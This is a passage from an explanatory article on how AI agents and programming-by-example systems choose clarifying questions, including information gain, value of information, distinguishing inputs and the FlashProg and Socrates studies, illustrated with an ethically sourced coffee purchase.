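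The plantation also scores one bit, but only if the agent hasn't already asked about the family farm. The two coffees get opposite verdicts under every reading, so a user who accepted the family farm will reject the plantation, and the agent learns nothing more. The agent therefore has to recalculate the scores after each answer. The same problem arises when it shows several coffees on one screen. *BatchBALD* (2019) describes how learning programs usually pick a batch by taking the items with the highest individual scores, which amounts to adding the scores up. The family farm and the plantation would add up to two bits, but asking about both yields only one.

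With the seller's estate, a yes would identify S, but three times out of four the answer will be no and three readings will remain. The score is −¼ log₂ ¼ − ¾ log₂ ¾, or about 0.81 bits, slightly less than the 1 bit from an even split. The loss is larger with more readings. Testing 16 equally likely readings one at a time takes 8.4 questions on average, compared with four if each question halves the set.

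The suspended farm looks the most borderline of the six, but the user's verdict on it wouldn't help the agent work out which reading the user holds. If yes and no are equally likely under every reading, H(a) and H(a | θ) are both one bit, because knowing the reading wouldn't help the agent predict the answer. An agent that chose the coffee it was least sure about would pick the suspended farm as readily as the family farm. The user's answer could still help the agent decide whether a suspended certificate counts, but the score would reflect this only if the agent split C into two readings, one that accepts suspended certificates and one that doesn't.

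Choosing examples this way is most useful when two readings rarely differ, because a handful of random examples would usually miss the difference, while a single coffee on which they differ reveals it. But whoever chooses the example must have thought of both readings and must find or describe such a coffee. When the readings are computer programs, software can automatically search for an example that separates them.

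### Unequal beliefs and mistaken answers

An agent that has read hundreds of listings with certificate logos may not consider the four readings equally likely. Suppose it gives C a probability of 70% and the others 10% each. The best question then splits the probability as evenly as possible, regardless of how many readings fall on each side. Here, that question is about a coffee that qualifies only under C, and it scores 0.88 bits, compared with 0.72 for the family farm. If the agent is confident in C only out of habit from reading listings, that bias will affect which questions it chooses.

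People also make mistakes. Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, allowed for this in a version of the board game Battleship in which one player asks yes-or-no questions about where the ships lie. Suppose the person answering gets it wrong with probability ε. Writing h(p) for the entropy of a yes-or-no answer whose chance of being yes is p, the score becomes:

Expected information gain = h(ε + (1 − 2ε)p) − h(ε)

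With an error rate of 10%, h(ε) is 0.47 bits. The expected information from the family farm example drops from 1 bit to 0.53, and from the seller's estate example from 0.81 to 0.41. The two answers that would have identified the reading without errors now leave the agent 81% sure of it.

Repeating a question also becomes somewhat useful. After the user accepts the family farm, asking about the plantation is worth 0.21 bits as a check on the first answer, though the hillside farm is the better choice because it is still worth 0.53 bits. These figures assume that mistakes are random, but a user who wrongly believes that certificates rule out child labour will make the same mistake each time.

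### Having a language model do the scoring

A shopping agent has to think of the possible readings itself, along with questions to separate them. In *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025) had language models do both. The model first generates a set of candidate solutions that fit everything the user has said, and then a handful of possible questions. It works out the answer to each question for each candidate and asks the question whose answers divide the candidates most evenly. It then discards the candidates that conflict with the user's reply and repeats the process. Kobalczyk and colleagues reasoned that models are better at producing solutions than at judging questions, so listing the solutions first should help.

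One test of this method used the game of 20 questions, shortened to ten, with 15 animals to guess. At each turn the model listed 20 animals and five questions. The score depended on where the right animal appeared in the model's final list of ten guesses, from 10 for first place to 0 if it was missing. GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 6.2 with the method and 4.9 when it simply asked the question it thought most informative. GPT-4o mini averaged 6.8 with the method and 5.5 without it. But when GPT-4o mini wrote five questions and picked the best by its own judgement, it averaged 6.6, so most of the benefit came from having several questions to choose from.

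Their second experiment is closer to the coffee problem. The user loosely describes a program they want. The model writes several programs that fit the description, then proposes a test case, which pairs an input with an output, and the user says whether it is right. The table shows how often the model's programs were correct after the user had judged four test cases, on an easier set of problems (HumanEval) and a harder one (APPS).

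| Problems and model | Test cases the model wrote directly | Test cases chosen by how they split the programs |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 70.8% | 85.6% |
| HumanEval, GPT-4o mini | 79.6% | 81.5% |
| APPS, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 62.4% | 71.3% |
| APPS, GPT-4o mini | 62.9% | 75.3% |

The method also allows questions with more than two answers, which can yield more than one bit of information. The agent could list all four readings and ask which one the user means, for a nominal gain of two bits. Kobalczyk and colleagues advise against this because the user has to examine every option. For vague criteria, listing the readings also has the same weakness as a paraphrase that states the rule, since a user who trusts certificates may pick C when they mean R.

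One simplifying assumption in the scoring is that all the candidates are equally likely. Kobalczyk and colleagues made this choice deliberately, and the 20-questions results support it. When they weighted the animals by the model's own probabilities instead, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score fell from 6.2 to 4.1 and GPT-4o mini's from 6.8 to 6.0. But equal weights work well only if the list is balanced. If the agent lists five slightly different versions of C and one of R, C gets five-sixths of the weight without any evidence for it. Kobalczyk and colleagues prompted the model for a "diverse and representative" set, which increased the variety.

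The method also assumes that the user answers truthfully and that each candidate allows only one answer. This sets H(a | θ) to zero, so the method cannot distinguish the suspended farm from the family farm. If the model's guesses about the suspended farm were split evenly between yes and no, the farm would score a full bit. Kobalczyk and colleagues acknowledge that people may answer wrongly or say "I don't know", and suggest penalising questions for which that is likely.

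*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) scores a question by the entropy of its answer minus the entropy that would remain if the model knew the thing it is trying to identify. The paper's example, with invented figures, is a game of guessing a celebrity. Whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal is hard to predict (0.89 bits), but it is almost as hard to predict once the celebrity is known (0.88 bits), so the question is worth only 0.01 bits. Whether the person is European has an entropy of 0.97 bits, which falls to 0.17 once the celebrity is known, so that question is worth 0.80 bits.

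They then tested the full score against the same score without H(a | θ). GPT-4o identified the right celebrity in 86% of games with the full score and 64% with the reduced one. For animals, whose features are more clear-cut, the gap was smaller, at 93% and 88%. A model that simply wrote its own questions succeeded in 45% of games in both categories. In a separate test on film tastes, which are vaguer than animals, the reduced score did no better than unguided questions, while the full score led to recommendations that suited the simulated users better. An agent that asks about words like "ethical" should therefore keep H(a | θ), which requires no extra predictions from the model because both terms come from the same ones.

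Newer models need less help choosing questions, at least in games. In Grand and colleagues' Battleship experiments, Llama 4 Scout, a small model, could already have deduced the answers to 18.5% of the questions it asked. Choosing among sampled questions by expected information gain cut that to 0.2%. GPT-5 rarely asked such questions, and the method did not significantly improve its play. Better questions alone barely improved Llama 4 Scout's accuracy, which rose substantially only when a separate calculation used the answers to choose its shots. A shopping agent could similarly ask about the right farm and then fail to use the answer when choosing what to buy.

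There is less evidence on shopping itself. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) describes a web-shopping assistant that chooses its questions by information gain and is more likely to find the product the customer prefers. *GuessingGame* (2025) found that an increase of one standard deviation in information gain per question was associated with 43% shorter guessing games.

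### When an informative answer changes nothing

An agent that maximizes expected information gain values every distinction between readings, even those that don't affect which coffee the user should get. If the co-operative's coffee is in stock at a fair price, the agent can buy it, since it qualifies under all four readings. The agent would still have two bits of uncertainty about what the user meant, but that wouldn't matter for this purchase.

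Decision theorists have a measure for this, the value of information, which dates from the 1960s. It is the expected improvement in the result if the agent can hear an answer before it acts. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to language-model agents as follows:

V(b) = max over actions x of Σ b(θ) U(θ, x)

Value of question q = Σ p(y) V(b_y) − V(b)

Here b is the agent's current belief about the readings, and U(θ, x) is how good action x is for a user who means θ. V(b) is the best result the agent can expect if it acts now, and b_y is what it would believe after hearing answer y.

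Suppose the co-operative's coffee has sold out, and the shop has only the family farm's and the plantation's left. After paying the price, the user gains $10 in value from a coffee they accept and nothing from one they reject. All four readings are again equally likely, and the user makes no mistakes. If the agent buys without asking, either coffee has an even chance of being acceptable, so the expected gain is $5.

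| Coffee the agent asks about | Expected information gain | Expected result after the answer | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family farm | 1 bit | $10 | $5 |
| Plantation | 1 bit | $10 | $5 |
| Seller's estate | 0.81 bits | $7.50 | $2.50 |
| Hillside farm | 1 bit | $5 | $0 |
| Co-operative | 0 bits | $5 | $0 |

Asking about the hillside farm would give the agent as much information as asking about the family farm, but it wouldn't help the agent decide what to buy. If the user accepts the hillside farm, they mean C or R, and the agent still can't tell whether to buy the plantation's coffee, which is right for C, or the family farm's, which is right for R. If they reject it, they mean P or S, and the agent again can't tell which coffee to buy. Asking about the seller's estate would give less information, but a yes would tell the agent what to buy.

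Simpler methods can also avoid worthless questions. *CLAIM* (2026) has several language models answer a request, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and selects the question that most reduces uncertainty over the groups. In the shop, that would mean grouping readings by the purchase they lead to. R and P would form one group, C and S another, and the hillside farm would score zero. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) similarly argues that learning programs should seek information about the predictions they will have to make. For an agent, those are its verdicts on the coffees actually for sale. Both approaches are easier to use because nobody has to estimate how bad each bad purchase would be, but they treat all bad purchases as equally bad.

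### When an unlikely reading deserves the first question

Some mistakes are far worse than others. Suppose only two coffees remain, both from farms where inspectors found children at work. One is certified but not on the seller's list, and the other is on the list but not certified. The agent has ruled out reading P based on past orders, and it assigns probabilities of 45% to C, 45% to S and 10% to R.

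A user who means C or S gets $10 of value from the coffee with the right paperwork and $6 from the other, since they mind the missing paperwork only a little. A user who means R would pay $50 to undo either purchase. The agent may also buy nothing, which is worth $0. If it buys one of the coffees without asking, the expected value is 0.45 × $10 + 0.45 × $6 − 0.10 × $50, or $2.20.

The agent could ask about the hillside farm, which separates reading S from C and R. Or it could ask about an estate that is certified and on the list but where inspectors found children working, which separates R from C and S.

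| Coffee the agent asks about | Expected information gain | Value if the wrong farm costs an R user $50 | Value if it costs them nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillside farm | 0.99 bits | $2.30 | $1.80 |
| Estate with children at work | 0.47 bits | $5.00 | $0 |

Asking about the estate yields half as much information as asking about the hillside farm, but is worth more than twice as much because it has a one-in-ten chance of preventing a $50 mistake. Otherwise, the user will say that the estate qualifies, and the agent will learn little about the paperwork. The hillside farm would be the better question if the mistake cost less than about $18.

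A real agent would have to guess these dollar amounts, but a rough guess is enough to choose the first question. The agent only has to judge whether a mistake about child labour costs the user more or less than about $18. Judging whether R should get 10% or 1% is harder. At 1%, with the same $50 at stake, the question about the estate would be worth only 50 cents and the one about the hillside farm about $2, so the agent would ask about the hillside farm first.

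### When to stop asking

Every question takes some of the user's time. If that time is worth c, asking the question has an expected result of Σ p(y) V(b_y) − c, while acting now has an expected result of V(b). The agent should therefore ask only if the value of the question is greater than c. Dong and colleagues apply this rule at each turn of the conversation. The agent finds the question with the largest value minus c, asks it if that difference is positive, and otherwise acts.

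If the shop has only the family farm and the plantation left, and one verdict costs 50 cents, the agent asks about the family farm, for a net gain of $4.50. If the user accepts it, readings R and P remain, and the family farm suits both. No further question can improve the purchase, so the agent buys with one bit of uncertainty left. An agent that kept asking until it was sure of the reading would also have asked about the hillside farm.

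Sometimes the agent can stop asking without evaluating any particular question, because no answer can be worth more than knowing the user's reading outright. If the agent is 97% sure that a coffee is acceptable, knowing for certain would add at most 3% of $10, or 30 cents, which is less than the cost of asking.

That calculation covers one kilo. Over a year of monthly orders, the same doubt costs $3.60, so a 50-cent question could pay for itself. The stock will also change, and when the family farm sells out, the difference between R and P may start to matter. Houlsby and colleagues point out that a learner often doesn't know in advance which decisions it will face or how serious its mistakes will be, which is a reason to measure information alone. The value of information suits a single purchase from a known stock, but expected information gain is a reasonable guide for a standing order,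 as long as the agent first asks about the distinctions where a mistake would cost the most.

The stopping rule can also stop too soon because it looks only one question ahead. Suppose the agent can ask only about the hillside farm and about a second farm that has a clean record and is on the list, but has no certificate and pays low wages. With the family farm and the plantation in stock, each question is worth $0 alone, but the two answers together identify the reading and are worth $5. An agent that valued the questions one at a time would ask neither, while one that chose them by information gain would ask both, because each answer provides one bit of information.

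### Tests of the value-based rule

Dong and colleagues tested their rule with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and a simulated online shop. In the shop, they removed details from the customer's request, so the agent might have to buy "a t-shirt" without knowing the size, colour or brand. They compared the rule with agents that asked a fixed number of questions or asked until they were confident enough, both tuned by hand for each task. Without any tuning, the rule matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

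The rule did worse when the penalty for asking questions was high. In one game with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it led the best rival by 1.36 points at a penalty of 0.05 per question. At a penalty of 0.20 it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked anything would have scored 0. It was evidently still asking questions whose penalty outweighed their benefit, perhaps because the model overestimated how much the answers would help.

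Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) compared the two measures in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, using ambiguous questions that an assistant had to answer. With GPT-5.4-mini, agents that aimed only to reduce uncertainty gave answers almost as good as the value-based agent's, but they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. Without the value-based method, GPT-5.4-mini asked for very few clarifications when its reasoning effort was above low, and its answers did not consistently improve with longer reasoning.

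In a simulated kitchen where agents had to discover preferences such as non-dairy milk, the value-based agent satisfied 56% to 59% of them. A model specially trained to ask questions satisfied 44%, though it asked about five times as many questions.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also let the user correct the assistant after it had answered. The value-based agent then asked less, since a correction would supply the same information. A shopping agent could likewise rely on the user to check the basket before paying, but the basket shows only some mistakes and never shows a farm that the agent left out.

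Real people also give less helpful corrections than simulated ones. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) had 19 people play a manager who knows facts that a planning agent needs, such as when a driver must be back. When the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of the people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of an ordinary simulated user's replies. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used only simulated users, so their agent may have relied on better corrections than a shopper would give.

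Tang and colleagues measure the value of a fact without probabilities. For each hidden fact, they calculate its regret, which is the loss the agent still risks under the safest plan while it doesn't know whether the fact holds. If one plan is best either way, the regret is zero and the agent doesn't need to ask. For the coffee buyer, that plan is the co-operative.

The 43 tasks from Tang and colleagues pair facts that change the best plan with similar facts that don't. In one task, an agent schedules rides for two vehicles, and vehicle 1's 10:00 return deadline changes the best schedule but vehicle 2's 10:40 deadline does not. Four leading models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the similar ones, so their questions only slightly favored the facts that mattered. Their first plans were unworkable on 58% to 98% of tasks. When Tang and colleagues gave the same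 models every fact at the start, that fell to between 5% and 28%, so most of the failures came from facts the models had not asked about.

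## How do programming-by-example systems ask the user to settle an ambiguity?

Programming-by-example systems infer a program from a few inputs and the outputs the user wants for them. The best-known product is Flash Fill, which Microsoft added to Excel in 2013. A user types the result they want beside one or two cells, and Excel fills in the rest of the column. Many programs usually fit what the user typed. This is a simpler form of the shopping agent's problem, because each candidate reading is a program that a computer can run on any input to see its output. Since 2010, researchers have therefore been able to find inputs for which the candidates produce different outputs and ask the user about those.

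### Why a few examples fit so many programs

Le, Raza and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Program Synthesis*, describe a user who wants to turn "323-708-7700" into "(323) 708-7700". To copy the area code, the program could start at the first character or the first digit, and it could stop after the third character, before the first hyphen or at the end of the first number. That makes six ways to copy the area code. If there are also six ways to copy the rest, 36 programs fit the example.

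The user then adds that "555.988.0139" should become "(555) 988.0139", which rules out every program that looks for a hyphen. A program that copies the first three characters and one that copies up to the end of the first number still give the same output. On "20-7946-0958", the first would copy "20-" and the second "20", but the user has no reason to think of that number.

Real systems have many more ways to describe a position in a text, and the possibilities multiply. According to *User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example* (Mayer, Soares and colleagues, 2015), up to 10³⁰ programs can fit a user's examples. MIT's *Introduction to Program Synthesis* lists two challenges for the field: finding a program that matches the examples and knowing that it is the one the user wanted.

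Flash Fill handled the second challenge by ranking the programs by how likely people are to want them and running the top one. Users can correct a mistake by glancing down the column of a short spreadsheet, but they may miss it in a long one. The Excel author John Walkenbach warned that the feature "can also lead to lots of bad data".

Showing the user the program didn't solve the problem. When Microsoft did this in a related tool, an expert user replied, "If you can understand this, you're a better person than I am." Le and colleagues found that even people who can program don't gain enough confidence from inspecting the resulting program. This is because the programs are hard to read and because users aren't sure what they want in unusual cases they haven't seen yet.

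### The distinguishing-input loop

Jha, Gulwani and colleagues (2010), in *Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis*, had the software look for the unusual cases. Their method builds short programs from a library of components and consults an oracle, which is anything that can supply the right output for a given input. It works in a loop:

1. Find a program that fits all the examples so far.
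2. Search for a second program that also fits them, together with an input on which the two programs give different outputs.
3. If the search succeeds, ask the oracle for the right output on that input, add the pair to the examples and go back to step 1.
4. If no such second program exists, stop, because all the programs that fit now behave identically.

The input found in step 2 is a distinguishing input, the counterpart of a distinguishing example for a criterion. A constraint solver searches for it. This software either finds values that satisfy a set of logical conditions or proves that none exist, so it can establish that no ambiguity remains among the programs it can build.

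Samanta's lecture slides, *Constraint-based Search, Part II*, contain a small task that can illustrate the loop. The program takes a row of eight bits and must return a row with a single 1, in the position of the input's rightmost 0. The first example is 00100101, which should give 00000010. A program that puts the 1 at the rightmost 0 fits this example, but so does one that puts it just left of the rightmost 1. On 00100000, the first program returns 00000001 and the second returns 01000000. The oracle answers 00000001, which eliminates the second program.

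Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, define the query in step 2 more exactly. They treat a program c as the set of all its input-output pairs. Given a set of examples X that c contains, the query is whether there is another program c′ such that:

c′ ≠ c and X ⊆ c′

If such a c′ exists, the reply gives c′ and an example on which c and c′ differ. They recommend the query for problems where checking a program against a full specification is slow or impossible, such as working out what a piece of disguised malware does. A researcher can run the malware to get the right output, so the malware itself can serve as the oracle.

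A person is a less dependable oracle. Jha and Seshia assume that every response is correct, so a single wrong answer eliminates the right program for good. The loop might then end with no program that fits, which at least reveals the problem, or return one that fits the mistaken answer.

The loop can also require many questions, because it chooses any input on which two candidate programs give different outputs. An answer might eliminate only one candidate and leave thousands.

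### Separating many programs at once

In *Information-theoretic User Interaction*, Tiwari, Radhakrishna and colleagues (2020) look for inputs that separate many candidate programs at once, which they call significant inputs. Finding the plan with the fewest questions in the worst case is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for every large problem. They therefore use a greedy method, which chooses one question at a time without planning further ahead. At each step, the system asks the user about the input whose output is most uncertain, as measured by entropy. This is the same as the information-gain rule when each candidate gives one definite answer.

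They illustrate it with three equally likely programs that extract part of a string.

| Input | Program 1 | Program 2 | Program 3 | Uncertainty about the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| foo1bar11baz | 1 | 1 | 11 | 0.92 bits |
| fooabara1baz | a | a | a1 | 0.92 bits |
| fooabar-1baz | a | 1 | -1 | 1.58 bits |
| uvw | nothing | nothing | nothing | 1.58 bits |

The first three are all distinguishing inputs, but only the third identifies the program whatever the user answers. On the last input, none of the programs returns anything, and Tiwari and colleagues count each failure as a different output. For example, "extract the first digit" and "extract the second digit" both fail on "ABC", but it would be a stretch to say that they agree about it. A shopping agent needs a similar rule. If a listing mentions neither a certificate nor the growers' pay, neither reading C nor reading P gives an answer,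 and the agent should ask what the user wants done with such coffees instead of recording that the readings agree.

A real dataset can have tens of thousands of rows, and the system has to respond within about half a second, so it works with samples. It takes some of the top-ranked programs and some random ones, groups similar-looking inputs into clusters, and considers a few inputs from each cluster. Clustering can also identify inputs worth asking about when the programs agree on the output. Suppose the user has shown that "12 in" should become "12", and the column also contains "30 cm". Nearly every program that fits the example would return "30", so "30 cm" is unlikely to be a distinguishing input. But the user may well want centimetres handled differently. Because "30 cm" looks different from the other rows, clustering puts it in its own group, and the system can ask about it.

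Tiwari and colleagues tested variants of the method on 791 text-conversion tasks, using the known correct outputs in place of a user. They counted a missed question when the system stopped with a wrong program instead of asking, and a needless question when it asked about an input that its current program already handled correctly. The table also shows how many tasks each variant solved within three rounds.

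| Method | Missed questions | Needless questions | Tasks solved within three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user finds each error | 4,840 | 0 | 109 |
| The system asks, without clustering | 3 | 5,082 | 110 |
| The system asks, clustering by inputs and outputs | 139 | 783 | 597 |
| The system asks, clustering by outputs only | 193 | 276 | 690 |

Without clustering, the system almost never stopped asking too early, but it asked more than six needless questions per task. Clustering by outputs reduced that to about one needless question for every three tasks, but led to 190 more missed questions. Tiwari and colleagues consider missed questions generally worse, because the user then has to find the error alone or ends up with a wrong program, while a needless question only requires the user to confirm. They add that needless questions irritate people and make them distrust the system.

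Ji, Liang and colleagues (2020) worked on the same problem independently in *Question Selection for Interactive Program Synthesis*. Their method, SampleSy, picks the input that would eliminate the largest share of the programs even if the user gave the least helpful answer. For yes-or-no verdicts on equally likely readings, this is equivalent to maximizing information gain, since both rules select the input that splits the readings most evenly.

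### FlashProg turns the first difference into a question

Mayer and colleagues tested how real users cope with these questions, which the earlier results don't show. They used FlashProg, a web application that extracts data from documents. The user highlights a few pieces of the text to extract, and FlashProg infers a program that highlights the rest.

In one example, a user of the programming-by-example system FlashProg wants a list of all the authors in a bibliography. After she highlights two names, FlashProg gets some of the others wrong. It then asks whether it should highlight "D. Richards" or "C. D. Richards", and whether the selection should include "and". After two rounds of questions, it has the right program.

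To produce such a question, FlashProg makes ten rival programs by replacing parts of its top-ranked program with their best-ranked alternatives. It runs them on the user's document and looks for the first place where a rival's selection differs from the top program's. The user can choose either selection or say neither is right. Their choice becomes a new example, and FlashProg infers the programs again.

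FlashProg takes the input from the user's data, whereas the solver in the 2010 loop could invent one. It also asks about the first difference without checking whether a later one would separate more programs, which is less ambitious than looking for a significant input. In the study and most of the other tests, five rounds were still enough for each kind of data the user wanted. If neither selection offered is right, the user can reject both and highlight the right one by hand.

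Mayer and colleagues compared these questions with a second way of settling ambiguity, a program browser that describes FlashProg's program in English and offers alternatives for each part. The 29 participants, most with years of programming experience, extracted data from a list of banks, a page of Amazon search results and a biology log. Each participant used a basic interface alone for one file, with the questions for another, and with the program browser for the third.

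| | Clarifying questions | Program browser |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer errors than with the basic interface | yes (p = 0.01) | yes (p = 0.06) |
| Average usefulness rating, out of 7 | 5.4 | 4.2 |
| Participants who used the feature | 27 of 29 | 13 of 29 |
| Greater confidence in the result | weak evidence (p = 0.07) | no significant difference |
| Greater trust in the program on new inputs | no significant difference | no significant difference |

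The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the feature had no effect, and researchers usually require it to be below 0.05. Only the reduction in errors from the clarifying questions meets that standard. Errors did not differ significantly between the questions and the browser, and neither feature changed how long people took.

Errors seemed to fall when the browser was available, even though more than half of the participants never opened it. Mayer and colleagues suggest that people may have looked at the screen for longer and caught more mistakes. If so, some of the benefit of the clarifying questions could also come from making people pay attention rather than from the questions' content.

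More than 50 others quit the study before finishing, so the ratings come only from people patient enough to complete it. The participants also had a sample result from the researchers to work towards, so they knew what the right answer looked like, which a person with a vague criterion may not.

It is reasonable that trust on new inputs did not increase, because FlashProg looks for differences between programs only in the current document. Two programs that agree there could still differ on the next one. An agent would have the same problem if it checked its reading of "ethically sourced" against this month's stock and then used that reading all year.

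### Socrates describes a situation instead

*Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, June 2026) presents Socrates, a system that asks about situations that needn't occur in the user's data. In the paper's example, Alice wants to blur every face in a photo collection except her own, and she edits one photo as an example. She happens to be the only person in that photo who is smiling, the only one with blonde hair, and so on, so many programs fit her edit.

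An earlier system might pick another photo from the collection and ask Alice to mark the faces to blur. The photo that best distinguishes the candidate programs may well be a crowd scene, which is tedious to mark and easy to get wrong. Socrates instead asks her to imagine a photo of herself and two other people. Alice is blonde, smiling and not on the far left. Person X is smiling and on the far left, but not blonde. Person Y is blonde, but neither smiling nor on the far left. Socrates asks which faces should stay unblurred.

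| What the program blurs | Faces left unblurred | Alice's answer if she wants this program |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone but Alice | Alice | Only Alice |
| Everyone who isn't smiling | Alice and X | Alice and Person X |
| Everyone who isn't blonde | Alice and Y | Alice and Person Y |
| Everyone who isn't on the far left | X | None of the above |

Each answer leaves just one of the four programs, so Alice only has to say what should happen to three people. She doesn't have to read the programs or find faces in a crowd.

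Formally, a question consists of a precondition φ, which describes a kind of input, and several postconditions ψ₁ to ψₖ, which describe possible results. If the user picks ψᵢ, Socrates keeps the programs that produce ψᵢ whenever φ holds. Every candidate program must fall under exactly one of the answers. The pruning power of a question is the share of candidates that it eliminates even if the user gives the least helpful answer:

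Pruning power = 1 − (programs under the most common answer ÷ all candidate programs)

If each of the four answers matches one program, any answer the user picks rules out 75% of the programs. If three of the four programs shared an answer, picking it would rule out only 25%, so Socrates tries to divide the programs evenly among the answers.

The questions that separate the most programs tend to be long, because they have to mention every feature on which some pair of programs differs. Socrates therefore subtracts a penalty for complexity:

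Score = pruning power − λ × complexity

Complexity is roughly the number of separate conditions in the question, and λ sets how much each condition lowers the question's score. Suppose one question has five conditions and eliminates at least 75% of the programs, while another has two and eliminates at least 50%. If λ is 0.05, the first question scores higher, 0.50 to 0.40, but if λ is 0.10, the second does, 0.30 to 0.25.

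Searching all combinations of preconditions and answers would take too long, so Socrates works in two stages. It first looks for a precondition under which as many pairs of programs as possible are certain to give different results, with a penalty for each condition it adds. It then groups the programs that behave alike under that precondition, merges the groups into at most four of similar size, and finds the shortest description that separates each group from the others.

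Another of Barnaby and colleagues' examples has three programs that add up two columns of a table. One keeps every row, one first removes rows with a negative number in the first column, and one first removes rows with a zero there. Socrates describes a two-row table whose rows start with −1 and 0. The three results differ in many details, but the answers need to mention only whether the result has two rows, a single row starting with 0, or a single row starting with −1. The language model GPT-4o phrases the question in ordinary English.

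### Perfect answers and real ones

Barnaby and colleagues tested Socrates on 157 tasks: 80 on tables, 15 on JSON files (a common format for nested data), 37 on editing photos and 25 on searching for them. Each task began with two examples and a set of programs that fitted them. The average size of this set ranged from about 50 programs for tables to about 1,100 for photo editing. An answerer that made no mistakes then replied to every question.

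Socrates found the right program in all 157 tasks. On the table and JSON tasks, SampleSy succeeded in 77.5% of cases and its successor LearnSy, which estimates the expected information gain, in 76.2%. On the photo tasks, SmartLabel succeeded in 85.5% of cases. SmartLabel, from *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (2025), applies SampleSy's worst-case rule to programs that rely on image recognition.

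The earlier methods mostly failed because they could ask only about inputs from a fixed pool. They stopped when the remaining programs agreed on every input in the pool, then picked one at random, which was sometimes wrong on other inputs. Similarly, if every certified coffee in a shop has a clean record and no other coffee does, an agent that asks only about the stock will never find out whether the user means certification (C) or a clean record (R). An agent that can make up examples could ask right away about a hypothetical certified farm where children work.

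Socrates' 100% success rate supports asking about imagined cases when the existing ones are too similar. It doesn't show that people find Socrates' questions easier, because the answerer never made a mistake. The right program was also always among the candidates, by design, and Socrates is proven to find it under those two conditions. For tables and photos, Socrates needed slightly over four questions on average, about as many as the other methods. On JSON files it needed 5.6, compared with 2.6 for SampleSy and 3.4 for LearnSy, but those two were right less than 65% of the time.

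Barnaby and colleagues ran a user study with 18 computer science students. Each student worked on three of the four kinds of task. For each kind, the student answered multiple-choice questions from Socrates on one task and concrete questions from SampleSy or SmartLabel on another. To answer a concrete question, the student had to produce the right output for a particular table, file or photo.

| Kind of task | Correct answers, multiple choice | Correct answers, concrete examples |
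|---|---|---|
| Tables | 93.8% | 86.7% |
| JSON files | 77.8% | 54.1% |
| Photo editing | 88.2% | 57.9% |
| Photo search | 92.3% | 57.8% |
| Overall | 88.5% | 64.1% |

The overall difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.00004). The students took 48 seconds per multiple-choice question and 56 per concrete one, but the difference in time was clear only for tables, where concrete questions required a lot of typing.

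Most of the mistakes Barnaby and colleagues describe were slips in applying a rule the student knew. One student had to count the messages each address had received and wrote two instead of three. Another left out an entry that should have appeared with an empty value. In a photo search for bicycles below people, the right answer was a blurred, half-hidden bicycle in the background. One student selected nothing, and another selected two wrong objects.

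The study therefore supports a narrower conclusion than "describe, don't show", because its two kinds of question differed in two ways. One described a situation and had the student pick an answer, while the other showed a real case and had the student construct an answer. FlashProg combines a real case with a choice of answers, which this study didn't test. A user judging a coffee only has to say yes or no, so most of these slips couldn't happen. The user could still miss the one important line in a long listing, as the student missed the bicycle, but an agent can reduce that risk by summarising the listing in a sentence or two.

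The students also applied a rule the researchers had given them in writing, so the 88.5% measures how well people work out what a known rule implies, not how well they can discover their own rule by looking at cases.

Even that accuracy leaves room for error over a session. Suppose one wrong answer eliminates the right program, and each answer is correct 88.5% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of keeping the right program through four questions is then 0.885⁴, or about 61%. For the concrete questions, it is 0.641⁴, or about 17%. People's mistakes aren't fully independent, so the true figures will differ, but they would still be well short of 100%. An agent that relies on such answers should treat a reading that conflicts with one as less likely instead of eliminating it.

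### Are fewer, harder questions better?

Barnaby and colleagues also removed parts of Socrates one at a time to see what each contributed. One version accepted any precondition that separates two programs instead of searching for the best one, much like the original distinguishing-input loop. The preconditions became a third shorter and the answers 39% shorter, but the number of rounds rose from 4.4 to about 8.9, so the user would have had about 35% more precondition text to read over a whole session.

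In another version, Socrates assigned programs to answers at random instead of balancing and merging similar groups. The number of rounds rose by 84%, and the descriptions of the answers became two and a half times as long. A third version kept the same groups but described them less concisely, which nearly tripled the length of the answers but hardly affected the number of rounds.

These tests again used the perfect answerer, for whom long questions are as easy as short ones. For a person, doubling the rounds might be worthwhile if the shorter questions were much easier to get right. A user who answers each question correctly 95% of the time has about a 63% chance of getting all nine right, slightly better than the chance of getting four right at 88.5% accuracy. Nobody has measured how accurately people answer the shorter version, so the best balance between question length and number of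 rounds is unclear. A sensible λ is probably higher for a shopper in a hurry than for a programmer checking code.

### When nobody can run the reading

No mathematical definition fixes which cases satisfy a criterion such as "ethically sourced". Reading C is close to a program, because an agent can look up whether a certificate is current. Reading R depends on whether a report is "credible", which somebody has to judge. If a language model judges this, the agent has only a prediction of what R implies, and that prediction may be wrong.

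The guarantees of the 2010 loop and of Socrates no longer hold after this change. A solver can prove that two programs agree on every input, but there is no way to prove that two readings of "ethically sourced" agree on every farm, so the agent can only report that it looked for a difference and found none. It also can't prove that the description it gives the user separates the readings as intended. Barnaby and colleagues consider the risk of a mistranslation by GPT-4o negligible, but GPT-4o was translating simple logical formulas built from a small vocabulary.

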